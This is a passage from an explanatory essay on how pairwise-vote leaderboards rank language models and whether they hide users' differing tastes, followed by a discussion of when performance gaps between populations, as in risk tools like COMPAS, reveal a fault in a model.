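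The fitted strengths are those that make the actual votes most probable. Leaderboards then rescale these strengths to resemble the Elo ratings used in chess, as *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes. On the usual scale, a model with a 400-point lead has 10 to 1 odds of winning a vote, and one with a 50-point lead wins 57% of votes.

True *Elo ratings* change after every vote. If model *a* beats model *b*, its rating $R_a$ rises by

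$$K\left(1-\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_b-R_a)/400}}\right)$$

and *b* loses the same number of points. *K* sets the size of the steps. A surprising win earns more points than an expected one. *SciArena* (2025), a leaderboard for questions about scientific literature, uses Bradley–Terry instead because Elo ratings can depend on the order of the votes. Neither formula includes anything about the voter.

### A winner that is nobody's favourite

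Suppose half of all users like short responses and half like long ones. They vote on a terse model, a thorough model and an all-rounder.

| Share of votes won | Users who like short responses | Users who like long responses | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-rounder against terse model | 40% | 90% | 65% |
| All-rounder against thorough model | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Terse model against thorough model | 93% | 7% | 50% |

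The Bradley–Terry ranking puts the all-rounder first, 108 points ahead of the other two models, which tie. But every user prefers one of those two and would choose it over the all-rounder 60% of the time. The all-rounder is a sensible choice if everyone must use the same model, because either of the others would leave half of users with a model they strongly dislike. If users can choose for themselves, though, those who follow the ranking end up with their second choice.

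Pooled votes may not reveal that users are split. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six models, *a* to *f*. In one population, 60% of users rank them from *a* to *f* and 40% rank them in the opposite order. The other population consists of ten equal groups with different orders, and every user's favourite is *a*, *b* or *c*. In both populations, the alphabetically earlier model of any pair gets 60% of the votes, so Bradley–Terry ranks the models from *a* to *f* both times. The top three include every user's favourite in the second population, but in the first they are the three models that 40% of users like least. Telling these populations apart requires several votes from the same user.

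### Do personal rankings really disagree?

In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) calculated a separate ranking for each of 115 Arena users with at least 25 votes, drawn from an early dataset of 13,383 users and 20 models. The average correlation between these personal rankings and the global one was 0.43 with Elo ratings and 0.04 with Bradley–Terry, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. They conclude that a global leaderboard is "actively misleading" for choosing a model.

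Both figures come from the same votes, which is a reason to doubt the lower one. If users' tastes were unrelated to the global ranking, their Elo rankings would not match it either. Gârbacea and colleagues calculated each user's Elo ratings from that user's votes alone, so smoothing could pull the models' ratings towards one another but not towards the global order. This counts against their suggestion that Elo smooths personal preferences towards the aggregate.

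A more likely explanation is that Bradley–Terry becomes unreliable with so few votes. If a model won its only contest, its estimated strength is infinite, so it can rank above a model that won nine out of ten. Under Elo with *K* = 32, the setting in the study, one win against an equal opponent adds 16 points, while nine wins and a loss add about 100.

Even the Elo figure may mostly reflect noise. The users entered an average of 59 different prompts each, while 20 models form 190 pairs. If a user casts *N* votes, spread evenly over the pairs of *m* similar models, the standard error of a model's rating is roughly

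$$174\sqrt{\frac{2(m-1)}{N}}\ \text{points}$$

The noise in a user's personal ratings has a standard deviation of about 140 points with 59 votes and 214 with 25. Suppose the true ratings have a standard deviation of 100 points and all users have exactly the same tastes. The expected correlation between a personal ranking and the global one is about $100/\sqrt{100^2+140^2}$, or 0.58, with 59 votes and 0.42 with 25. If the true ratings had a standard deviation of 150 points, the expected correlations would be 0.73 and 0.57, and a correlation of 0.43 would suggest some real disagreement. The study's confidence intervals don't resolve this, because they cover uncertainty in the average over users, not the noise in each user's ranking.

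Some votes are also close to arbitrary. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 prompts in a later Arena dataset were only greetings. The responses to them often barely differed, yet users picked a winner 79% of the time, compared with 72.5% for all prompts.

To check whether a user has stable tastes of their own, researchers could split the user's votes in half, calculate a ranking from each half, and see whether the two rankings resemble each other more than they resemble another user's. Gârbacea and colleagues report no such check. They did find that a user's topics and writing style helped to predict their Elo ratings, with an error 35% lower than when they predicted the average for everyone. This is limited evidence of real differences, because the test included only 18 users and the researchers had chosen the prediction model's design based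 on its results for those same users.

### What repeated votes add

Asking a user to compare the same two models again helps distinguish personal taste from chance. Suppose that in one population, every user votes for model A 52.4% of the time. In another, four-fifths of users vote for model A 65% of the time, and the rest vote for model B 98% of the time. With one vote per user, model A gets 52.4% of the votes in both populations. With two votes per user, a user's two votes agree 50% of the time in the first population and 63% in the second.

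The difference also affects the average. If more consistent votes reflect stronger preferences, as the Bradley–Terry formula assumes, B is better on average in the second population because B's supporters care much more than A's do. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, study how to recover the ranking by average benefit to users. One vote per user can't guarantee the right order, however many users take part. The number of repeated votes needed per user and task grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average benefit between two models, so halving Δ adds a fixed number of votes. One of their methods, which varies the number of repeats at random, used between 1 and 2.24 votes per user and task on average in simulations.

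The method needs repeated votes on the same pair and task, and Arena's existing data have too few. Aiyer and Shao point out that a dataset from January 2024 had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, or fewer than three per user.

Their result concerns the average ranking, for which errors cancel out over many users. A personal ranking requires far more votes. An evaluator would need about 190 votes on a single pair of models to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a user who prefers one model 60% of the time from a user who is indifferent. It therefore remains unproven either that most people's rankings are unrelated to the global one or that tastes are nearly uniform.

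### Differences by age

A group supplies many more votes than one person. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) reports on HUMAINE, a study in which 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compared 28 models. Prolific, a company that recruits paid participants for research, ran the study and drew them from 22 groups defined by country and by age, ethnicity or politics. Participants chose their own topic and sent at least three messages, each to two unnamed models at once. They then picked an overall winner and compared the models on four specific qualities.

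The researchers extended Bradley–Terry with adjustments for each voter's age, ethnicity and politics, shrinking the adjustments when the data gave little support for them. They also weighted the results to match census data. Rankings varied most by age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium, for example, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

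Many of the lower-ranked models had statistically indistinguishable scores, so a tiny change in score can move one of them two or three places. But this is also true of the shifts for politics and ethnicity, so it probably doesn't explain why the shift for age was about twice as large. The age groups may also have talked about different things. If younger people asked more about technology, for example, the shift could reflect the models' strengths in different subjects rather than a difference in taste.

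The study also found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a 95.6% probability of being the best model overall, and it ranked first on all four specific qualities. Other models' ranks varied by quality. Grok 3 was second for performing the task but eighth for communication style, so its overall rank would mislead someone who cares mostly about style.

### Giving large groups a place near the top

Haghtalab and colleagues keep a single ranking but change what it must achieve. They require *local stability*, a condition from the theory of electing committees. The top *k* models, $W_k$, are locally stable if, for every model *x* outside them,

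$$P(\text{a user prefers }x\text{ to every model in }W_k)\le\frac1k$$

A ranking is locally stable if this holds for every *k*. In the six-model example where 40% of users have the reverse order, the top three are *a*, *b* and *c*. Those 40% all prefer *f* to these three models, and their share exceeds the limit of one-third. Moving *f* to second place solves the problem, since everyone's favourite is then in the top two. For *k* = 1 the limit is 100%, so the condition doesn't restrict which model comes first.

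Their algorithm builds the top *k* in rounds:

1. It asks a sample of users to compare models and picks a set that suits many of them.
2. It sets aside the users whom this set suits and picks a smaller set for the rest.
3. It repeats this with ever smaller sets and combines them.

To get a full ranking, it does the same for the top 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, adding the new models each time.

The proven guarantee is much weaker than local stability. It limits the share of dissatisfied users to about 16/*k* for one set of *k* models, instead of 1/*k*, and to about 64/*k* for the full ranking. On a leaderboard of 20 models, 64/*k* is always above 100%, so the guarantee for the full ranking has no effect.

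Haghtalab and colleagues tested the algorithm on 20 leading models, using simulated users whose tastes clustered around Arena's rankings for different kinds of prompt. The algorithm's rankings were stable for every *k*. The Bradley–Terry ranking was also stable for every *k* when tastes were very diverse, but it was unstable for the top four and top five when users closely followed their cluster. The simulation shows that instability is possible with rankings like Arena's, but not how common it is among real users.

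The number of votes the method needs from each user grows roughly in proportion to *k*, and the platform must choose each pair based on earlier answers, so existing votes can't be used. The method also assumes that users always give the same answer about the same two models, which is doubtful given how people voted on greetings.

### Several winners instead of one

Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, propose replacing the single ranking with a small *portfolio* of rankings. They used 89,193 Arena votes with a clear winner, on 52 models and prompts in 116 languages. They fitted 389 Bradley–Terry rankings, one to all the votes and the others to subsets such as Thai prompts or Portuguese creative writing. A ranking *covers* a vote if it gives the actual winner at least a chosen probability of winning. Their simplest algorithm builds the portfolio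 by repeatedly adding the ranking that covers the most votes not yet covered. The number of rankings it needs is always within a logarithmic factor of the smallest possible.

The portfolio of five rankings covered over 96% of the votes, compared with 21% for the global ranking. Moondra and colleagues take this to mean that nearly all users belong to one of five clusters of taste. But a vote counts as covered if any of the five rankings predicts it. Five random rankings with a confident prediction for every pair would cover about 97% of votes, because all five would pick the wrong winner only 1 time in 32. Two confident rankings in exactly opposite orders would cover every vote. Coverage is useful to a new user only if we can tell in advance which ranking applies to them.

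The researchers also tested the rankings on the same votes they had fitted them to. Some subsets had as few as 50 votes for up to 52 models, and a ranking can fit so few votes almost perfectly by chance. As further evidence of disagreement, they report that most votes are canceled out by a vote for the other model in the same pair, but this would happen even if all users had identical tastes. When a model wins 60% of its votes against another, 80% of the votes between them cancel out.

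Language may still matter, since subsets defined by language gave more sharply separated scores than random subsets did. To establish this, the researchers would have to predict votes they had held back. They would also have to test their portfolios of language models this way, because they inferred each user's opinion of most models from the same rankings. In these portfolios, six models cover about twice as many votes as the global top six.

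A portfolio can instead aim to protect the worst-served group. In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) choose a model by lottery, giving each model a probability of being picked. Their *robust lottery* has the highest guaranteed win rate against any opponent in any group. The guarantee can't exceed 50%, because the opponent could be the same lottery.

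With Arena votes divided into four language groups, an ordinary lottery based on the pooled votes always chose Gemini 2.5 Pro. The robust lottery divided its probability among Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4, which raised the lowest win rate among the groups. This method works with existing votes, but someone has to define the groups, and each group needs enough votes. Adding an inferior copy of a model doesn't affect the other models' chances of being chosen, but it can change a Bradley–Terry ranking.

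However, a lottery doesn't match people with their favourite models. In the example with short and long responses, the robust lottery would always pick the all-rounder, which wins at least 40% of votes against any model in either group. Choosing between the terse and thorough models by coin toss would guarantee only about 28% of votes.

### A ranking for each prompt

A user who wants help with databases may only care how models do on database prompts. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that a stable ranking takes 3,000 to 5,000 votes. Only 0.6% of Arena's prompts involve SQL, a database language, so a separate ranking for them would require close to a million votes in all.

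Frick and colleagues avoid this by training a language model to read a prompt *z* and predict a strength $\theta_i(z)$ for every model on the leaderboard. The chance that *i* beats *j* is then the Bradley–Terry formula with these strengths:

$$P(i\text{ beats }j\mid z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i(z)-\theta_j(z))}}$$

The researchers trained the model on up to 1.5 million votes covering 130 language models, so it can apply what it learned from similar prompts to one it has never seen. On 41,507 held-back votes, the largest versions predicted the winner much better than the global ranking did. Their improvement over the global ranking was several times as large as the global ranking's improvement over a coin toss. This is stronger evidence of real variation than the studies of personal rankings or portfolios offer, because the researchers tested the model's predictions on new votes.

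They also built a router, which sends each prompt to the model with the best predicted result. In January 2025 the router took first place on Arena, 25 points above the previous leader. That lead corresponds to winning about 54% of votes between the two. The router is optimal if the predicted strengths are right and votes on each prompt follow the Bradley–Terry formula.

A user needs only past prompts, not votes, to get a personal ranking. But two people who supply the same prompts get the same ranking. If users who like short responses and users who like long ones ask the same questions, the method will still recommend the all-rounder to both. It can distinguish them only if their prompts reveal what they like.

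### Letting users set the weights

Jung and colleagues sorted 135,634 Arena votes on 53 models into 400 narrow topics and 53 broader categories. About 30% of the prompts concerned software development, so programmers influence the global ranking much more than other users, such as people who want recipes. The researchers' interactive tool lets users select categories, give each a weight and see how the ranking changes.

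This requires no new votes and makes the weighting visible, but it doesn't guarantee accuracy. The 400 topics average 339 votes each, so a typical model appears in only about 13 votes per topic. Someone who puts all the weight on one topic will get a ranking that is mostly noise. The broader categories average about 2,560 votes, still fewer than Frick and colleagues consider necessary for a stable ranking. The tool also can't separate users who disagree about the same category. Ten practitioners tried it, and their comments suggest it helped them question the global ranking, but the study was too small to show whether they chose better models.

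### What one ranking still does well

A company that must choose one default model for everyone needs an overall comparison, and pooled votes are an easy way to get one. They are also reliable for comparing any two models that every group ranks in the same order.

A single ranking is also a good starting point for a personal one. Suppose a user's tastes typically raise or lower a model's rating by 50 points from the global value. With 59 votes, the error in the user's own ratings is about 140 points, so the best combination of the two gives the user's votes a weight of

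$$\frac{50^2}{50^2+140^2}\approx 11\%$$

and the global rating the other 89%. This is the same shrinkage that improves estimates for hospitals with few patients. After 1,000 votes the error would fall to about 34 points, and the user's own votes would deserve a weight of nearly 70%.

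## When does a gap between populations show a fault in the model?

A gap that is too large to be sampling noise may still have causes other than a bad model. One population may have harder cases, a different rate of illness, less reliable labels or a less typical sample.

### More borderline cases in one group

Suppose a model estimates each patient's risk of an illness, and its estimates are exactly right, so that 10% of the patients with an estimated risk of 10% are ill. It predicts illness when the risk is above 50%. Some patients are clear cases, with a risk of 10% or 90%, and the rest are borderline, with a risk of 40% or 60%. The model's predictions are correct for 90% of the clear cases and 60% of the borderline ones.

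| | Clear cases | Borderline cases | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80% | 20% | 84% |
| Group B | 40% | 60% | 72% |

High and low risks are equally common among both kinds of case, so half of each group is ill. The model is 12 percentage points less accurate for group B, but no model with the same inputs could be more accurate for either group. A developer could close the gap only by making the model less accurate for group A, for instance by reversing its prediction for 150 clear cases in every 1,000 patients.

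Whether a case is borderline depends on the model's inputs. If a blood test could separate patients with a 40% risk into those who are almost certainly healthy and those who are almost certainly ill, adding it would raise accuracy. The lower accuracy without the test would not be a fault in the model, though the hospital may be at fault for leaving the test out.

### Different base rates

A group's *base rate* is the share of its members who have the outcome. Suppose everyone's risk of a disease is either 10% or 40%, and doctors treat anyone whose risk is above 25%. If half of one group and a tenth of another have the higher risk, the groups' base rates are 25% and 13%. Among people who would never have become ill, doctors treat 40% in the first group and 7% in the second, even though they treat everyone with the same risk alike.

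*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) applies this argument to COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica had reported that COMPAS had a higher false-positive rate for black defendants than for white ones in Broward County, Florida. In the county's data, police rearrested 21% of black and 12% of white defendants for violent offences, so even exact risk estimates would be expected to give unequal false-positive rates. The paper's own model, fitted to the same records, ranked defendants by risk about equally well in both groups, with an AUROC of 0.76 for black defendants and 0.75 for white ones. When the researchers made the estimates for black defendants less precise, the false-positive rates became equal only once the AUROC for that group had fallen to 0.57, barely better than chance.

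The COMPAS data also contain a gap that does show a fault. The scores did not account for gender, and fewer than half of women with a score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men with the same score. The tool therefore overstated women's risk, and accounting for gender would correct this.

Comparing outcomes across groups for people with the same score is a useful check, but a model can pass it and still be bad. The paper describes a bank that predicts defaults from an applicant's postcode alone. If black and white applicants within each postcode default equally often, the scores are calibrated for both groups. But the bank would turn away creditworthy black applicants in poorer areas because it ignored their incomes and credit histories.

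### Unreliable labels and unusual samples

Rearrest is an imperfect measure of reoffending. If police watch one neighbourhood more closely, its residents will be arrested more often for the same behaviour, and a model that predicts arrests well will overstate their risk of reoffending. Faulty labels can also hide a gap. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) mentions systems that use healthcare costs as a stand-in for illness. People with poor access to care have lower costs, so these systems underestimate their need for care. A test that treated costs as the right answer would not reveal the problem.

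The way cases enter the dataset can have the same effect. One simulation in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* includes 80% of the people without the outcome in both groups, but only 50% of those with it in the first group and 25% in the second. For people whose true risk is 50%, a model that fits these data perfectly would estimate a risk of about 38% in the first group and 24% in the second. The model would look perfectly calibrated when tested on more data collected the same way, so finding the error requires outside knowledge of who is missing.

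### Four causes of a gap

The same paper classifies gaps by how the groups differ, assuming the sample is representative. The examples in the table are invented.

| Case | What differs between groups | Example | What to hold equal in a comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The mix of inputs, but not the risk that goes with them | One hospital has older patients | The inputs |
| Outcome shift | The risk among people with the same inputs | One group worked with asbestos, which nobody recorded | The best risk estimate |
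| Label shift | How common the illness is, but not how ill patients look | One region has an outbreak | The outcome |
| Presentation shift | How ill patients look | A heart attack causes different symptoms in one group | The best risk estimate |

In all four cases, even the best possible predictor may perform better on average for some groups than for others. Giving the model each person's group as an additional input would not help under covariate shift, but it generally would in the other three cases. A developer can therefore train a second model with the group included and see whether its predictions are better.

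The last column depends on how the model uses group membership. Under label shift, holding the outcome equal explains the gap only if the model doesn't use group membership. The "best risk estimate" comes from a model that makes full use of it.

### Comparing like with like

To hold a characteristic equal, the paper reweights the whole population to resemble one group. Each test case *i* with characteristic $v_i$ gets a weight $w_i$, the probability that a person with that characteristic belongs to group *g*. The evaluator then calculates

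$$T_g=\bar\ell_g-\frac{\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on case *i* and $\bar\ell_g$ is the group's own mean loss. If the characteristic explains the gap, $T_g$ should be close to zero.

With 1,000 patients in each of groups A and B, group B has 400 of the 1,200 clear cases and 600 of the 800 borderline ones, so each clear case gets a weight of 1/3 and each borderline case a weight of 3/4. The reweighted accuracy of the whole population is 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 60, or 72%, which equals group B's accuracy.

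Now suppose the model is right about only 50% of borderline cases in group B, but still 60% in group A. Group B's accuracy falls to 66%, while the reweighted figure is 67.5%. The difference is only 1.5 points because group B supplies most of the borderline cases in the population it is compared with. Reweighting group A alone gives 72%, which shows the full 6-point shortfall. But if two groups have little in common, comparing them directly can give a few cases enormous weights.

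The researchers tried their method on census data from California, comparing racial and ethnic groups. Differences in the inputs explained more of the gaps for a model that predicts income than for one that predicts enrolment in public health insurance. For the insurance model, adding race and ethnicity as inputs improved predictions for nearly every group.

But weighted comparisons can miss a fault when the model does equally badly on the same kinds of cases in both groups. If the model is right about only 50% of borderline cases in each group, its overall accuracy is 82% in group A and 66% in group B, because group B has more of those cases. The weighted comparison shows no difference, even though improving the model on borderline cases would help group B more.

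### Measuring loss against the best achievable

*Regret* is the model's loss on a population minus the lowest loss that any available model could achieve there:

$$\text{regret}_c(h)=R_c(h)-\min_{h'\in\mathcal F}R_c(h')$$

Here $\mathcal F$ is the set of models the developer could have used. In the last example, the best achievable accuracy is 84% for group A and 72% for group B, so the regret is 2 points for A and 6 for B. Of the 16-point gap in accuracy, 12 points come from the difficulty of the cases and 4 from the model.

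*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) shows how this changes the choice of model. A developer must predict the same number, either 0.3 or 0.6, for two populations. The true value is always 0.1 in the steady population, and is 0 or 1 with equal probability in the noisy one. The loss is squared error.

| | Predicting 0.3 | Predicting 0.6 |
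|---|---|---|
| Loss, steady population | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Loss, noisy population | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Regret, steady population | 0 | 0.21 |
| Regret, noisy population | 0.03 | 0 |

A developer who minimises the highest loss chooses 0.6, which lowers the noisy population's loss by 0.03 and raises the steady one's by 0.21. Minimising the highest regret leads to 0.3. But Agarwal and Zhang also give an example where regret is the worse guide. In a version of that example, one model has losses of 0.50 and 0.90 on two populations, and another has 0.51 and 0.40. If a third model has zero loss on the first population but does badly on the second, the highest regret is 0.50 for the first model and 0.51 for the second. Minimising the highest regret therefore selects the first model, although the second is far better for one population and almost as good for the other.

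The best achievable loss is also hard to estimate. In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) trained a model to predict whether people earn more than $50,000, and its error rate was about 8.5 points higher for men than for women. With one method, they estimated the lowest possible error rate at 10–19% for men and 4–7% for women, which could explain the whole gap. With another, they estimated it at 0.1–4.0% for men and 0.1–2.7% for women, which would explain less than half of the gap. Both methods indicate that men's incomes are harder to predict, but they give different estimates of how much harder.

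It is easier to show that some of the loss is avoidable. If the developer's model has an error rate of 34% on a population and another model with the same inputs has 30%, at least 4 points of the loss are avoidable, provided the difference isn't sampling noise. If no known model does better, the loss may still be avoidable, since it's possible that nobody has tried hard enough to reduce errors for that population.

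### The case for the average

Suppose a company can cut the error rate by 1 percentage point for 95% of its users or by 5 points for the other 5%. Over a million decisions spread evenly among users, the first option prevents 9,500 errors and the second prevents 2,500. If each error does the same harm, choosing the second means accepting 7,000 more errors to help the smaller group. The average score across all users is also more precise than a small group's score.

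The average is one of many ways to weight the groups' errors. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) describes policies that minimise a weighted average of two groups' errors. Changing the weight gives different compromises between the two groups.

Training a model to do better for its worst-served group may not help that group. In *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used three databases of hospital records to predict deaths, long stays and readmissions. They compared ordinary training on all patients with separate models for each group, balanced sampling and several methods aimed at the worst-served group. With few exceptions, ordinary training did best for every group.

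Trying to equalise scores can do more damage if it leads to *levelling down*, which means reducing a gap by making the better-served group worse off without helping anyone else. Mittelstadt and colleagues give the example of a cancer-screening system that misses more cancers in black patients. The developer first flags more black patients as high-risk, until flagging more would cause too many false alarms. If a gap remains, the developer can close it by labelling some white patients low-risk, so that the system misses more of their cancers.

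Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, measured this effect on US census data. A method that sets separate thresholds to equalise error rates lowered accuracy by 13.3 points, both overall and in the worst-served combination of race and sex. Among the cases where the method narrowed a gap by race or sex, only 1.7% kept accuracy within one point of the original model, so an auditor who checked accuracy would have rejected nearly all of them.

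Levelling down can also happen in a product. After a legal settlement, Meta changed its ad delivery to make audiences more balanced. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that the change reduced the differences the settlement measured. But the change also raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw ads for opportunities.

These objections apply more to equalising scores than to helping the worst-served group. A developer who maximises the worst group's accuracy has no reason to harm a better-served group unless doing so helps the worst one. But the developer may sacrifice too much elsewhere for a tiny gain, as with the noisy population.

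### Minimum standards and harms that do not cancel

Someone can reject equality as a goal and still hold that every population is entitled to a minimum level of performance. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose *minimum rate constraints*, such as a rule that a screening system must catch at least 80% of cancers in every group. If it catches 90% in one group and 70% in another, the developer has to lower the alarm threshold for the second group, which causes more false alarms there, but has no reason to change the threshold for the first. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) similarly combines equality with a baseline for each group, which rules out levelling down. Someone still has to choose the minimum, and every available model may fall short of it for some populations.

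Adding up errors also assumes that a benefit to one person can make up for harm to another. A patient whose cancer goes undetected gains nothing from a stranger's correct diagnosis. Harm doesn't always grow in proportion to the error rate, either. Someone whose dictation software gets one word in twenty wrong can correct the mistakes, but at one word in two the software is useless. One compromise is to keep adding up harm but give each further error more weight for people the model already serves badly.

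### Users who leave

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, add a practical objection to the average, which is that badly served users may stop using the product. If a group has $N_t$ users in one period, a share $\nu(R)$ of them stay when their loss is *R*, and *b* new users arrive, the number in the next period is

$$N_{t+1}=N_t\,\nu(R)+b$$

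Suppose two groups start at equal size and each gain 1,000 new users per period. The share of each group that leaves per period equals the model's error rate for that group, 10% in one and 40% in the other. The pooled error rate starts at 25%. It falls to 16% as the groups settle at 10,000 and 2,500 users, although the model hasn't changed. If the developer then retrains the model on current users, the group with the higher error rate supplies only a fifth of the data, so its error rate may rise further.

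This can happen even when a model starts out fair. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated two equally large groups with similarly high accuracy, where improving the model for one could make it worse for the other. Random fluctuations eventually made one group smaller, and in most runs the model's accuracy for that group dropped rapidly after about 300 rounds of retraining. When they instead trained against the worst reweighting of the data within a chi-square radius, accuracy for the smaller group stayed at about 80%.

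They also had crowdworkers retype tweets using different autocomplete systems and asked whether they would keep using those systems. In a simulation based on the answers, the robust training method raised the share of users who stayed from 70% to 85% among those assigned tweets in African American English, and slightly lowered it among the others. The evidence is indirect, because the participants were copying other people's tweets and nobody observed them leaving.

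The argument applies mainly to products that people can stop using. A hospital patient can't easily opt out of a sepsis alarm, so poor performance won't remove the patient from the data in the same way.

### Choosing a remedy

Chen and colleagues divide a population's expected loss into three parts, each of which needs a different remedy. *Variance* is the loss from learning on a limited sample, *bias* is the loss from using a type of model that doesn't suit the population, and *noise* is the loss that remains even for the best possible predictor with the same inputs.

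More training data reduces variance. In the income study, the gap in missed high earners between men and women shrank by 40% when the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. A developer can extrapolate from such trends to estimate the effect of adding more data. Chen and colleagues estimated that even unlimited data would leave a gap of about 8 points in false positives, roughly the gap they had measured.

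If the same inputs imply different risks in different groups, the developer can add the group as an input or train a separate model for each group. Wisconsin, for example, uses separate risk-assessment tools for men and women. But each separate model has less data to learn from. When Chen and colleagues trained separate models in preliminary tests on their data, error rates rose for both groups.

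When noise is the main cause, the developer needs better inputs. The income model missed 41% of high earners among female managers but only 16% among male managers. Chen and colleagues suggest that the available inputs may explain more of the variation in managers' pay for men than for women, in which case more detailed job categories could narrow the gap. Until better inputs are available, a warning can help if users can act on it. A doctor who knows that most of group B's cases are borderline can order another test before relying on the prediction.

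Whether to release the model to a population depends on what its members would get instead. The original model is wrong about 28% of group B's patients, the lowest error rate possible with its inputs. If doctors working without it are wrong about 35%, withholding it because of the gap would leave group B worse off. If they are wrong about only 20%, because they notice things that aren't in the records, the hospital shouldn't rely on the model for group B, even though the model has no fault a developer could fix.
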